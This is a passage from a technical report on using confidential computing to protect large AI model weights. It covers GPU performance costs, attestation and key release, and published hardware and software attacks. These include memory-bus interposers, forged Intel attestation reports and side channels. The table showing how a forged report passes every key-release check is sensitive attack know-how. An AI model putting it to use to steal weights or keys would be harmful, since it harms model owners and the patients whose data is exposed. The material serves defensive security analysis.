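A context is the workspace that a program opens on a GPU. Copies within one context run one at a time, but several contexts together reached 34 GB per second. Opening eight contexts takes 5.2 seconds, the same time the example server takes for its whole copy to each GPU, so using them saves time only if the loader opens them in advance. All these runs used protection, so they show the differences between loaders but not how much of the 287 seconds protection causes. Loading 400 GB at the default loader's speed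 would take half an hour.

### The cost of serving

Khan and colleagues ran each serving and training test twice on one server with eight B200s and the same disks, changing only whether the GPUs and the virtual machine were protected. The three researchers work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential hosting, so they benefit from reporting low overhead, though they also report some high figures.

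| Work | Loss with protection |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
| Serving on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |

One cause is the price of each command. When the processor tells the GPU to run a small program, sending the command takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, or about 12 more. In one test, vLLM, a widely used serving program, sent about 185 commands for each step, in which the model adds one token to every answer in progress:

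185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

That is close to the measured delay, which stretched each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds and cut output by a third.

Engineers can avoid most of this overhead with CUDA graphs, which record a series of commands once and replay it with a single command. Khan and colleagues wrote a test program that needs 181 commands per step. Protection made each step 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands separately, but only 4 per cent longer when one graph covered the whole step. The vLLM test already used graphs, but many commands remained because vLLM splits the graphs at every attention layer.

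The 12 microseconds is best treated as a minimum, because Khan and colleagues measured about 31 microseconds per command with all eight GPUs in one protected group.

The 34 to 39 per cent loss comes mainly from the small copy that returns new tokens from the GPU to the processor after each step. Normally the processor prepares the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode the copy blocks the program that schedules the work, and the GPU sits idle. A software patch that moves the copy to a separate thread, combined with full graphs, almost eliminated the loss on one GPU. Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of a similar loss on a B300 with one vLLM option, which stops the program from trying to prepare the next step during the copy.

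Software can't remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. The slowdown occurs mostly while the model processes the prompt, so it takes up a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. For prompts of 1,024 tokens, the performance loss was 14.4 per cent with 256-token answers and 1.1 per cent with 2,048-token answers, although repeated runs gave a loss nearer 3 per cent for the longer answers. A hospital can expect a loss in the low single digits if the model writes full reports, but should plan for 14 per cent or more if it mainly needs short labels for patient records.

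### Less favourable results

Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference, ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, on eight B300s with unmodified vLLM. Confidential mode increased the delay between tokens by 118 per cent for a single short request and by 49 per cent for 32 requests with long prompts. Serving software adapted to confidential mode reduced the increase to about 1 per cent in their best cases.

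NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance with protection on. In its own test of a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs, protection lowered throughput by 1 to 7.5 per cent, and only two of the 14 settings reached 98 per cent of normal throughput.

Training results differ more. Verma and Drean measured losses of 18 to 32 per cent, compared with 10 to 13 per cent in the Confidential.ai tests. Their largest losses came from LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA involves less arithmetic per step, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step. Results also depend on the number format. Khan and colleagues found that training with 8-bit numbers took 24 per cent longer under protection.

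All these Blackwell figures come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, and many rest on single runs. The companies agree that confidential computing barely slows arithmetic on the GPU and that communication causes the performance loss. An owner should measure that loss on the actual model, with typical prompts and answer lengths, before signing a contract for capacity.

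Older results for Hopper include some from outside the industry:

| Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich | Inference on an H100 | Throughput 4–8% lower, with smaller losses for larger batches and inputs |
| Verma and Drean | Busy Hopper GPUs, untuned software | About 14% loss |

Hopper also performed poorly when models had to move in and out of memory. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) tested one H100 that switched between several language models and found latency 20 to 30 per cent lower with protection off. An owner serving several registered models should therefore give each its own GPUs if possible.

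In confidential mode, Blackwell can lose a larger share of its speed than Hopper, even though it is faster overall. Its arithmetic takes less time, but communicating with the CPU takes about as long as it does on Hopper. Blackwell's confidential mode also stops the switches between GPUs from adding up partial results, because those switches are outside the trusted boundary, so the GPUs have to add them instead.

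### Four GPUs or eight

A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the 400 GB model fits on four, with each holding 100 GB of weights and leaving 83 GB for data from current requests. Using fewer GPUs also reduces the encrypted traffic between them. In Khan and colleagues' test of the 229-billion-parameter model, four GPUs delivered 94 per cent of the output of eight and lost half as much performance to protection.

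The example owner could therefore run two copies of the model on one server, as Verma and Drean recommend for services that need quick answers. If each copy has its own virtual machine, one can keep answering while the other restarts. This gives the hospital some backup without a second server, though a power cut would still stop both copies. Each GPU would also have twice as much to load, which takes about 10 seconds.

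The test has two limitations. The model uses only 6 billion of its 200 billion parameters for each token, and a model that uses all 200 billion would probably benefit more from eight GPUs. Yin and Wang also started two four-GPU confidential virtual machines side by side on B300s, but did not run workloads on them.

Some common ways to speed up a model need retesting under protection. In speculative decoding, the system predicts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, which requires extra exchanges between the CPU and the GPU. In Verma and Drean's tests on a single Blackwell GPU, speculative decoding roughly tripled the performance loss from protection, to about 70 per cent.

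### Missing timers and stale GPUs

Confidential mode restricts the GPU's precise timers because they could leak information about the work. Programs that rely on these timers can receive invalid readings, including negative durations. Serving software often times several versions of a calculation and keeps the fastest, so false timings can lead it to keep a slow version, which slows the model down without any error message. NVIDIA's patches read a different clock on the GPU instead.

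Engineers also can no longer use profilers to see where a program spends its time on the GPU. They can still profile the CPU from inside the virtual machine and measure total throughput. The GPU's debug mode provides more detail on a test server, but it adds delays of its own.

Earlier programs can also leave a GPU in a bad state, in which it reports 100 per cent utilisation while doing less work and drawing more power. Khan and colleagues first measured a 16 per cent performance loss on a workload whose true loss was 2 per cent, and traced the difference to this fault. Rebooting cleared it, but a production server that reboots must repeat attestation and load the model again.

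The software that assigns GPUs to virtual machines can also hold outdated records. This prevented Yin and Wang from testing all eight GPUs in their B300 server together. They recommend checking the state of the connections between GPUs before starting a virtual machine.

### Updates that block the key

Besides firmware updates, NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists new drivers, host kernels and guest images as routine changes that can make the key service reject an uncompromised server.

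The operator should therefore announce each update in advance. The owner should test it on a spare machine and approve the new values before the operator updates the production server. NVIDIA also advises keeping the old values so that staff can reverse an update, but the key service should stop accepting the values for any version with a known security flaw.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* gives tests to run before the first real key reaches a server. They include:

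| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Start the approved virtual machine and request a harmless test key | The key arrives only after attestation succeeds |
| Change the number of virtual processors | No key |
| Let the data needed for attestation expire | Attestation fails before any key release |
| Disconnect the key service | The model stays off, and the error identifies the key and the request |
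| Have the model owner disable the key | Decryption fails at start-up |

The processor test shows that even a small change can cause an outage. If an operator gives the virtual machine a few more processor cores to make it faster, it will no longer start.

### Restarting after a crash

A crash erases the session keys and the weights in GPU memory, so the server has to repeat the whole launch. The best published speeds give a rough minimum for the example server:

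| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Assign the GPUs to the virtual machine | 10–20 s |
| Start the virtual machine, attest and receive the key | Varies |
| Read, decrypt and check 400 GB | 28 s |
| Copy 50 GB to each of eight GPUs | 5 s |

The steps with known times add up to 43 to 53 seconds. These times come from different machines, so a real restart will probably take longer, and an untuned loader could extend it to many minutes. If the key service is offline, the restart must also wait for somebody to connect it. Attestation happens only at start-up, so it doesn't slow later answers.

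### Proprietary models on customers' machines

According to Zhou and colleagues, organizations in finance, healthcare and government commonly use private deployments, in which the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. Some owners of closed models now combine such deployments with confidential computing.

Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which it manages inside customers' data centres. An NVIDIA executive quoted on Google Cloud's page for the service says that the platform uses Blackwell GPUs and confidential computing. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the service runs Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and supports confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs. The report presents this as protection for the customer's data, but the same hardware can also keep the weights from the customer, provided that Google controls the release of the keys.

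NVIDIA also says that SpaceXAI and Dell use Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and that Deepgram, which makes speech models, works with Fortanix to keep its weights encrypted there. Because NVIDIA sells the GPUs, a buyer should ask the model owners for details.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs models on servers for Apple's devices. Google Cloud confirms that it is extending this service to its own data centres with Intel TDX and Blackwell GPUs. The machines there belong to Google rather than to Apple or a customer.

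NVIDIA also publishes a general design for placing closed models on customers' machines. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider uploads the decryption keys to a key-management system on the customer's premises. NVIDIA says the provider "retains exclusive control" of the weights, but that depends on how well this system restricts access to the keys. Before uploading a key, the provider therefore needs to know who can change the release policy and whether hardware prevents the customer from copying the keys out.

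## Physical attacks on memory and attestation keys

A customer who runs a proprietary model on its own premises can open the server at any time. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with this physical access can defeat the memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's server processors with equipment costing about $50 to $1,000. The worst result for a model owner was the theft of an Intel processor's attestation key, because the owner's key service uses attestation reports to control who gets the key to the weights.

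### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's confidential virtual machines, states that the encryption engines are in the processor's memory controllers, so data is plaintext in the caches and ciphertext in the memory modules. An attacker can fit an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its motherboard slot to record or redirect the traffic.

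Both companies mix the data's physical address into the encryption, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. Nothing else in the encryption changes between writes, so writing the same data to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

Suppose the registry program keeps the status of version 6 at one address in protected memory, and somebody with an interposer watches that address:

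| Time | The program writes | The observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved | 7F3A… |
| 2 | withdrawn | C209… |
| 3 | approved | 7F3A… |

The observer can't decrypt anything without the key. But if they learn from an announcement that the owner withdrew version 6 at time 2, they know what C209… means and can recognise it whenever it reappears. With enough such matches, they can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings for that address.

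An interposer that can also write could put 7F3A… back after a withdrawal, and the processor would decrypt it as "approved". The record number in the key service wouldn't reveal this rollback inside protected memory, because the loader has already checked that number.

A dictionary is of little use for reading model weights. Each dictionary covers a 16-byte block (Intel, 2025), which holds eight 16-bit weights and has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to collect. Cryptographic keys are more exposed, because software often processes them a few bits at a time and each step has only a few possible results.

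Intel's older SGX for desktop computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. *Obelix* (2025), a paper on side-channel defences, explains that those chips protected only a small amount of memory, so they could keep a fresh number for each piece of it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, describe the change as a step back that let Intel raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. The processor handles memory in lines of 64 bytes, so a counter for each line would require

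2⁴⁰ ÷ 64 ≈ 17 billion counters,

or about 137 GB at 8 bytes each. The counters would themselves be in exposed memory, so the processor would also need a hash tree over them and would have to check it as it read data. According to *TEE Anchor*, Intel discontinued the desktop design partly because of its performance.

Intel's paper rates the protection of confidentiality against physical attacks as "partial" and lists no protection against replay, even in the stronger of the two modes that its chips offer. "Partial" means that the encryption works if the attacker sees the ciphertext only once, for instance after pulling the memory modules out of a server, but not if the attacker can watch the data change.

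### BadRAM, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Four attacks between 2024 and October 2025 exploited these weaknesses. Two of them, BadRAM and Battering RAM, make two addresses point to the same memory location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't guard. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware that checks for such duplicates at startup. Battering RAM evades this check by behaving like normal memory during startup and redirecting addresses later. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both attacks, says Battering RAM needs only limited access to the motherboard.

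WireTap and TEE.fail, both from a team including researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observe memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail set-up from second-hand parts for under $1,000, and say a hobbyist could do the same. They note that earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are two generations of server memory.

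| Attack | Hardware affected | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | A memory module, or in some cases only software | About $10 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Interposer in the server | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key, in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Interposer in the server | About $50 | Reading and writing of SGX memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory |
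| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Interposer in the server | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, in about 15 minutes; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

The figures for BadRAM come from SecurityWeek, and The Hacker News (2025) describes what Battering RAM does to encrypted memory. The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs. The post also describes how the WireTap team used a forged attestation report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data in SGX. The network then sent the team the secret from which its machines derive their shared keys. A key service for model weights also relies on an attestation report when it decides whether to release a key.

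### Attestation keys from an updated processor

On Intel machines, SGX and TDX reports both depend on the same small Intel program, which runs in SGX. The program holds a key that Intel has certified for that processor and uses it to certify the keys that sign reports. The program's data passes through ordinary memory modules, so an interposer can observe it.

Chuang and colleagues explain that the program's signing routine processes the secret key a few bits at a time and fetches a table entry for each group. Deterministic encryption lets the observer recognise which entry the program fetched and so learn those bits. The team recovered the key from a single signing operation.

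Whoever has this key can sign a report for any TDX or SGX program, including one that doesn't exist. According to the Ritual engineer's post, the team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed with Intel's highest status, "UpToDate". That status shows that a processor has current firmware, but not whether somebody has put a device in its memory slot. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, updating the microcode (low-level software that a chip maker can change after sale) can't fix the encryption engine.

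On AMD, the team took signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine, but did not report taking AMD's attestation key. *TEE Anchor* names SGX and TDX as designs that keep the attestation key in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach it. Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's newest processors, prevents the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it did not stop a device on the memory bus from doing so. For a model owner, the AMD result means that an operator might extract keys from the loader even if the operator can't forge a report.

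TEE.fail also defeated attestation checks on NVIDIA GPUs without compromising a GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential containers, describes the processor as the "attestation trust anchor" for a GPU in confidential mode. The GPU signs its own report, but a verification service may treat that report and the processor's as separate evidence. Intel's attestation service, for example, collects independent evidence for the virtual machine and the GPU, according to its documentation.

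Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation report from another computer as their own. Together with a forged TDX report, it satisfied the checks of two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. Both applications, one of which was a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

### What a forged report would do to the 400 GB model

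Suppose the example server has Intel processors and the operator has extracted the attestation key from one of them. The operator already has the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key on its disks, so it only needs to get the owner's key service to unwrap the data key.

The operator can do this with an ordinary program that makes its own temporary pair of keys and presents a forged processor report. Every check in the key-release exchange then succeeds:

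| Check | Why the forged request passes |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain and revocation | Intel certified the stolen key and doesn't know of the theft |
| Challenge | The forger signs the report after receiving the random number |
| Code measurement | The forger copies the approved loader's hash |
| Firmware version and mode flags | The forger fills in acceptable values, and the processor really is up to date |
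| Temporary public key | The report contains the hash of the forger's own key |
| GPU reports | The forger passes on genuine reports from real GPUs |

The key service encrypts the data key for the operator's program, which can decrypt all 400 GB and copy them anywhere.

The operator needs to do this only once. If it sends the false request during a planned restart, the owner's log shows one key release, as expected. Encrypted links between the GPUs wouldn't prevent the attack, and neither would a list of permitted processors, because the operator's server is on that list.

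The registry's hash tree and signatures still work for an honest loader, but they protect only the model's integrity, and the operator can bypass the loader. Whoever runs the server could also read hospital patients' prompts while showing the patients valid attestation reports.

Later work has also undermined confidence in AMD's attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The attack runs unauthorised code on the chip's security processor and extracts the secret seed behind its attestation keys. AMD derives a separate key for each firmware version from that seed, so an attacker with the seed can sign reports as if the chip were running the newest version. Meta's fix for WhatsApp, which reads the version from AMD's certificate, wouldn't detect this. An owner should exclude Milan processors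 from the machines that may receive the key.

### Outside the threat model

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption, as it had stated in a 2021 publication. Intel (2025) therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It advised anyone relying on a machine to understand how that machine is physically protected. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the new attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, but keeps the same position.

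AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings, according to CyberInsider. The failure was in processors that NVIDIA's customers depend on, rather than in its GPUs.

The vendors have a reasonable case when the server is in a large cloud provider's data centre. They published the limits in advance, and the provider has little to gain from attacking its own customers. The forum post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that excluding the host from the trusted parties is a bad threat model. In Glaze's view, the technology is meant to make it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data, and one whistleblower could destroy a provider that stole from its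 customers.

Security expert Bruce Schneier takes the opposite view in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* adds that companies promote TEEs for servers at remote sites, where physical protection is weakest. According to Chuang and colleagues, vendors build server TEEs for data centres and leave physical security to the operator, but many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator.

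The on-premises model falls into this gap if the hospital or its IT contractor is the adversary, because the threat model then excludes the attacker the owner most needs to stop. NVIDIA's assurance of exclusive control doesn't hold against a customer willing to spend $1,000 and open the case. A TEE still stops intruders who have only software access, and it makes theft a deliberate act that can be penalized under a contract, but these protections aren't enough on their own for weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

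### Guarded sites

An attacker needs physical access to the server to use an interposer. According to the Ritual engineer's post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An outsider would have to get past all of them, install the interposer in a running data centre and get the data out, probably with several people's help.

An insider would find the attack easier, because it takes about 15 minutes. A government that can order the provider to cooperate may not need to open the server at all. The guards therefore protect the owner against outsiders and lone employees, but not against the provider as a whole or the government with authority over it.

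Using several providers makes a service more reliable but increases the risk of model theft. If five operators run the same model, one honest operator can expose a false answer by comparing results, but keeping the model secret requires all five sites to be secure, since a thief has to succeed at only one. An owner who keeps a second copy of the repository at another site in case of an outage has to guard that site equally well.

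### Tying a report to a known data centre

An ordinary attestation report gives no evidence of where the machine is, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025). To exclude machines outside a guarded site, the key service needs a second signed statement, in which the data centre confirms that it holds that particular processor.

*TEE Anchor* does this with the permanent identity number that Intel, AMD and Arm give each chip:

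1. The organisation that runs the data centre reads the number from evidence signed by the chip maker.
2. It signs a certificate for that number and publishes it.
3. The key service checks the attestation report as usual and takes the number from the verified evidence.
4. It releases the key only if a current certificate from a trusted organisation contains the same number.

An attacker can copy the published certificate but can't attach it to another machine. Even a report forged with a stolen key carries the number of the chip the key came from. The attacker would therefore have to steal a key from a machine registered to the organisation. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. An organisation can also revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

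Several other schemes use the same idea:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK, AMD's signing key for cloud providers | AMD, for a registered provider | AMD SEV-SNP | Intended only for cloud providers |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | Doesn't check the hypervisor |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Intel TDX in the prototype | Adds the TPM's own flaws; a TPM report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
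| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Confidential machines at member sites | Each machine needs a costly inspection and a majority vote |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | Depends on that organisation's physical security |

DCEA, Rezabek and colleagues' design, gives the strongest evidence about the rest of the machine. It compares measurements from the TEE with those from a TPM certified by the cloud provider to show that both come from the same server. When a customer rents a whole server, it also checks the hypervisor. An owner who rents from a single cloud company probably doesn't need DCEA. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) says that Intel's simpler scheme may be enough when one company, or several bound by contract, provides the hardware and runs the software.

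These schemes are still at an early stage. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), published in July, sets out a draft format for Intel's statements. Intel has since released a first tool, which extracts the machines' identity numbers, according to Benny_Intel in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. zkVerify (2025), a member of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, describes the ceremony in which the alliance registered its first five machines at two hosting companies, OVH and Leaseweb. Flashbots' checking software can now test whether a machine is in Google's cloud (*Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks'*). Phala, which makes dstack, also lets users confirm that work runs on approved processors in verified data centres.

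A certificate records a machine's location at the time of registration. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest data centre could remove a registered server, which would still pass verification until its certificate expired or the provider updated its inventory. Short-lived certificates and surprise inspections would shorten that period.

Someone could also have stolen the key before the server arrived, for instance if the server was bought second-hand. *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting a machine's identity data when it enters service. On Intel hardware, a factory reset creates a new identity for POE, so certificates for the old identity no longer match.

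None of this helps when the hospital is the adversary. The hospital can truthfully certify that the server is in its own building, where it has physical access to the memory. If the owner signs the certificate instead, it proves which server the owner installed, but not whether anyone has opened it since. The owner could place the server in a third party's data centre near the hospital and let the hospital use the model over a network. This loses some of the benefit of running on the premises, but puts the memory modules out of the hospital's reach.

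### Memory integrity and freshness

Intel's stronger memory mode adds a 28-bit check code to each 64-byte line. The code depends on the ciphertext, the address and a secret key, so the processor detects changed or moved lines. Intel says this gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 processors with performance cores.

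The code has to fit in space that the memory normally uses to correct errors. Intel (2026) acknowledges that this leaves less room for error correction and makes the memory less reliable. A server holding a hospital's only copy of a running model might therefore crash more often.

The mode doesn't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because those attacks observe memory without changing it. It also accepts an old line if an attacker puts it back at its original address with its old code. In the toy example, the processor would still read "approved" after the withdrawal. Preventing this requires a counter for each line or another way to distinguish the latest write from earlier ones.

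Programmers can hide some data without new hardware by mixing fresh random values into it on every write. Intel recommends this for data with few possible values, though it takes extra storage. Adding a random value only once just means the attacker has to build a larger dictionary. A loader could protect its keys this way, but the owner can't apply the fix to Intel's attestation program, which Intel writes.

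### Binding the GPU to the processor

An attacker can use a report from a GPU in another computer only if nobody checks which computer the GPU is in. To check this, the measured loader can confirm that it has an encrypted session with each of the eight GPUs on the owner's list, then include their identifying numbers in the processor's report.

This binding is sound only if the processor's report is genuine, because an attacker who has stolen Intel's attestation key can forge a report with any GPU values.

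Sending the data key from the key service directly to each GPU, over a channel that ends inside the GPU, would protect the weights better. A forged processor report would then be useless, because the processor would never handle the plaintext weights. The Ascend prototype works this way, but NVIDIA's current design does not. GPU memory is also harder to attack than server memory, because it has no slot for an interposer.

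### Enclosures that respond to tampering

The key-wiping enclosures proposed for governing AI chips could also stop someone from fitting an interposer, but they are still designs. On a server, an enclosure would have to cover the processor, the memory modules and their connections. This would make routine repairs difficult, since only someone the owner trusts could replace a failed memory module.

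The forum post describes a research project, expected to take four years, on chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. Such a chip would protect a stored key, but TEE.fail captured a key while a program was using it. The chip would therefore also have to keep the whole signing operation out of external memory.

Until such hardware is available, an owner who must place weights on a customer's premises can keep the servers in a locked cage with dedicated cameras and numbered seals, and have the owner's staff replace parts. If a seal breaks, the key service should withhold keys from that server until somebody has inspected it and reset its identity. But an attacker needs only about 15 minutes, so the weights may already be stolen if staff don't read the alarm until the next morning.

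## Attacks through software, timing and model outputs

A locked cage keeps people away from the memory modules, but the operator still controls the host's software, and users send prompts to the model. The operator can look for flaws in the processor's protection or measure how long the server's operations take. A user can look for bugs in the serving program or use the model's answers to build a copy of it.

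### Flaws in the processor's isolation

The main processor has to keep the host out of the confidential virtual machine's memory. AMD's processors do this with a reverse map table, which records the owner of each page of memory (a small block, usually 4 KB). Before the host can write to a page, the processor looks up the owner.

The table is also in memory, so it needs protection too. Schlüter and Shinde (2025) found in *RMPocalypse* that a malicious host could write to the table while AMD's security processor was setting it up. Overwriting 8 bytes was enough to defeat SEV-SNP. They used the flaw to turn on debugging in a virtual machine that should have forbidden it, and to fake attestation. Either attack would have let the operator of the example server get the data key.

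*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) does in software much of what an interposer does on the memory bus. AMD lets the host move a virtual machine's pages to other addresses, where the processor re-encrypts them. On processors without ciphertext hiding, the host can also read the encrypted pages. By comparing ciphertexts after these moves, it can test guesses about what a page contains. The attack recovered passwords and cryptographic keys this way.

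*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) attacks integrity instead. A host that shares a processor core with the virtual machine can shift the virtual machine's stack pointer, which marks where a program keeps its working data. The program then uses the wrong values or returns to the wrong place. The attack recovered an RSA signing key from one faulty signature.

Intel's TDX has had serious flaws as well. In February 2026, engineers from Google and Intel published a review of its code. One flaw they reported, in the feature that moves a running virtual machine to another server, let the host make the virtual machine debuggable and read its contents.

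| Flaw | What a malicious host gained | Remedy | What the key service should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (AMD) | Access to protected memory, false attestation | New firmware | Minimum firmware version |
| Heracles (AMD) | Passwords and keys from memory | A setting that forbids page moves; ciphertext hiding on newer chips | The flag for that setting |
| StackWarp (AMD) | Control over a program's steps | New microcode | Minimum microcode version |
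| Migration flaw (Intel) | The virtual machine's contents | New TDX module | Minimum module version |

These checks work only if the report lists the correct versions. An owner can't assume that it does on AMD's Milan processors, because their attestation seed has been stolen. The checks also come too late to stop an attacker who exploited the flaw before the manufacturer learned of it.

A server that loaded the model the day before a vulnerability is announced keeps serving it on the unpatched firmware. A model owner who issues expiring permissions can refuse to renew them until the operator has installed the patch and restarted the server.

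### Reading keys one instruction at a time

A side channel reveals information through timing, power use or similar effects, without direct access to the data. The host is unusually well placed to exploit side channels because it decides when the virtual machine runs. It can interrupt the machine after every instruction, called single-stepping, and take a measurement each time.

In *CounterSEVeillance*, Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) found that the host could read 228 performance counters while a confidential virtual machine ran on an AMD processor. These counters record events such as how many branches a program takes. By combining them with single-stepping, they extracted a 4,096-bit RSA key from a single signature in less than eight minutes. AMD's newest server processors can hide the counters from the host.

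Intel TDX includes a defence against single-stepping. If interruptions come too quickly, the TDX module runs a random number of further instructions before it returns control to the host. Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024), in *TDXdown*, defeated this defence in two ways. They distorted the module's measurement of elapsed time so that it failed to detect the single-stepping. They also found that the defence itself leaked how many instructions the virtual machine had run, which was enough to recover a signing key from wolfSSL, an encryption library.

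Both attacks work because the library takes different steps for different keys. Multiplying matrices takes the same steps whatever the weights are, so single-stepping the model would reveal very little about them. The data key is a better target, and it is probably most exposed when the loader unwraps it with a temporary private key. Owners should use "constant-time" encryption code for this step, which takes the same steps for every key.

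### A timing channel between GPUs

Two tenants with separate GPUs can still affect each other through the server's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026) that one tenant can use this effect to monitor another tenant's language model.

The attacker needs no administrator rights. A program on the attacker's GPU repeatedly reads the attacker's own area of main memory and times each read. Writes to main memory from the victim's GPU slow these reads by competing for the same memory controller, the circuit that handles requests to the memory chips. On a two-socket server, a read took 845 nanoseconds with no competing traffic. A victim using the same controller added 336 nanoseconds, while one using the other socket's controller added 0.3 nanoseconds.

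The delay depends less on how much data the victim writes than on how many different pages it touches. The IOMMU translates the memory addresses that devices use and blocks forbidden ones. Song and colleagues think that writing to many pages forces it to look up more addresses in main memory. The signal vanished when they turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on.

They used the channel in three ways:

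| Use | Best result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperating program on the other GPU sends data | 20 bits per second, with no errors in 512 bits | Needs a program on the victim's side |
| Estimate the length of each answer | Rank correlation of 0.99 with the true length | Worked on six of nine new runs of the three larger models |
| Detect whether the model refused a request | 95.5 per cent balanced accuracy on a very small model | Failed on models whose refusals are as long as their answers |

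None of these recovers a weight. The estimates also worked only on models that don't fit on the GPU and so constantly move data between it and main memory. Song and colleagues tried hard to get a signal from a production set-up, vLLM with a program that stores temporary data in main memory, but their detector did no better than guessing.

The 20 bits per second matter more if someone has planted a malicious program inside the protected virtual machine. Sending the example model, even at 4 bits per weight, would take

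8 × 10¹¹ bits ÷ 20 bits per second = 4 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,270 years.

Sending the 256-bit data key would take 13 seconds.

The example server is a poor target for this channel because its model fits in GPU memory and one virtual machine has all eight GPUs. Song and colleagues found no usable signal in transfers through bounce buffers, which current confidential modes use, but they didn't test confidential mode itself. TEE-I/O would remove those buffers, so owners should repeat the tests when they adopt it.

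On a shared server, putting tenants on different memory controllers removes almost all of the signal. Alternatively, the victim can pad its memory use so that it looks constant. With padding to 256 MB, even an attacker who had retrained on the padded traffic could only guess, but nobody has measured how much padding slows a production server.

Other timing attacks on shared connections have similar limits. Jain and colleagues describe them as revealing coarse properties, such as a model's size or architecture, which makes them much weaker than attacks that recover weights. An owner who publishes the model's size loses little from these timing attacks. A hospital might care more, because the timing and length of answers reveal something about its work.

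### Bugs in software that attestation approved

Attestation proves that the server runs the approved program, but not that the program is free of bugs. The serving program is the most exposed part of the protected virtual machine because it reads whatever users send, and it also has access to the weights.

vLLM's developers fixed one such bug, CVE-2025-62164, in November 2025. Some vLLM servers accept prompts as ready-made arrays of numbers instead of text. A malformed array could corrupt the server's memory, which could crash the program and might let the sender run code of their own. On the example server, that code would run inside the TEE. It could copy the weights back through the GPU's permitted channels, and the attestation report would look the same as before.

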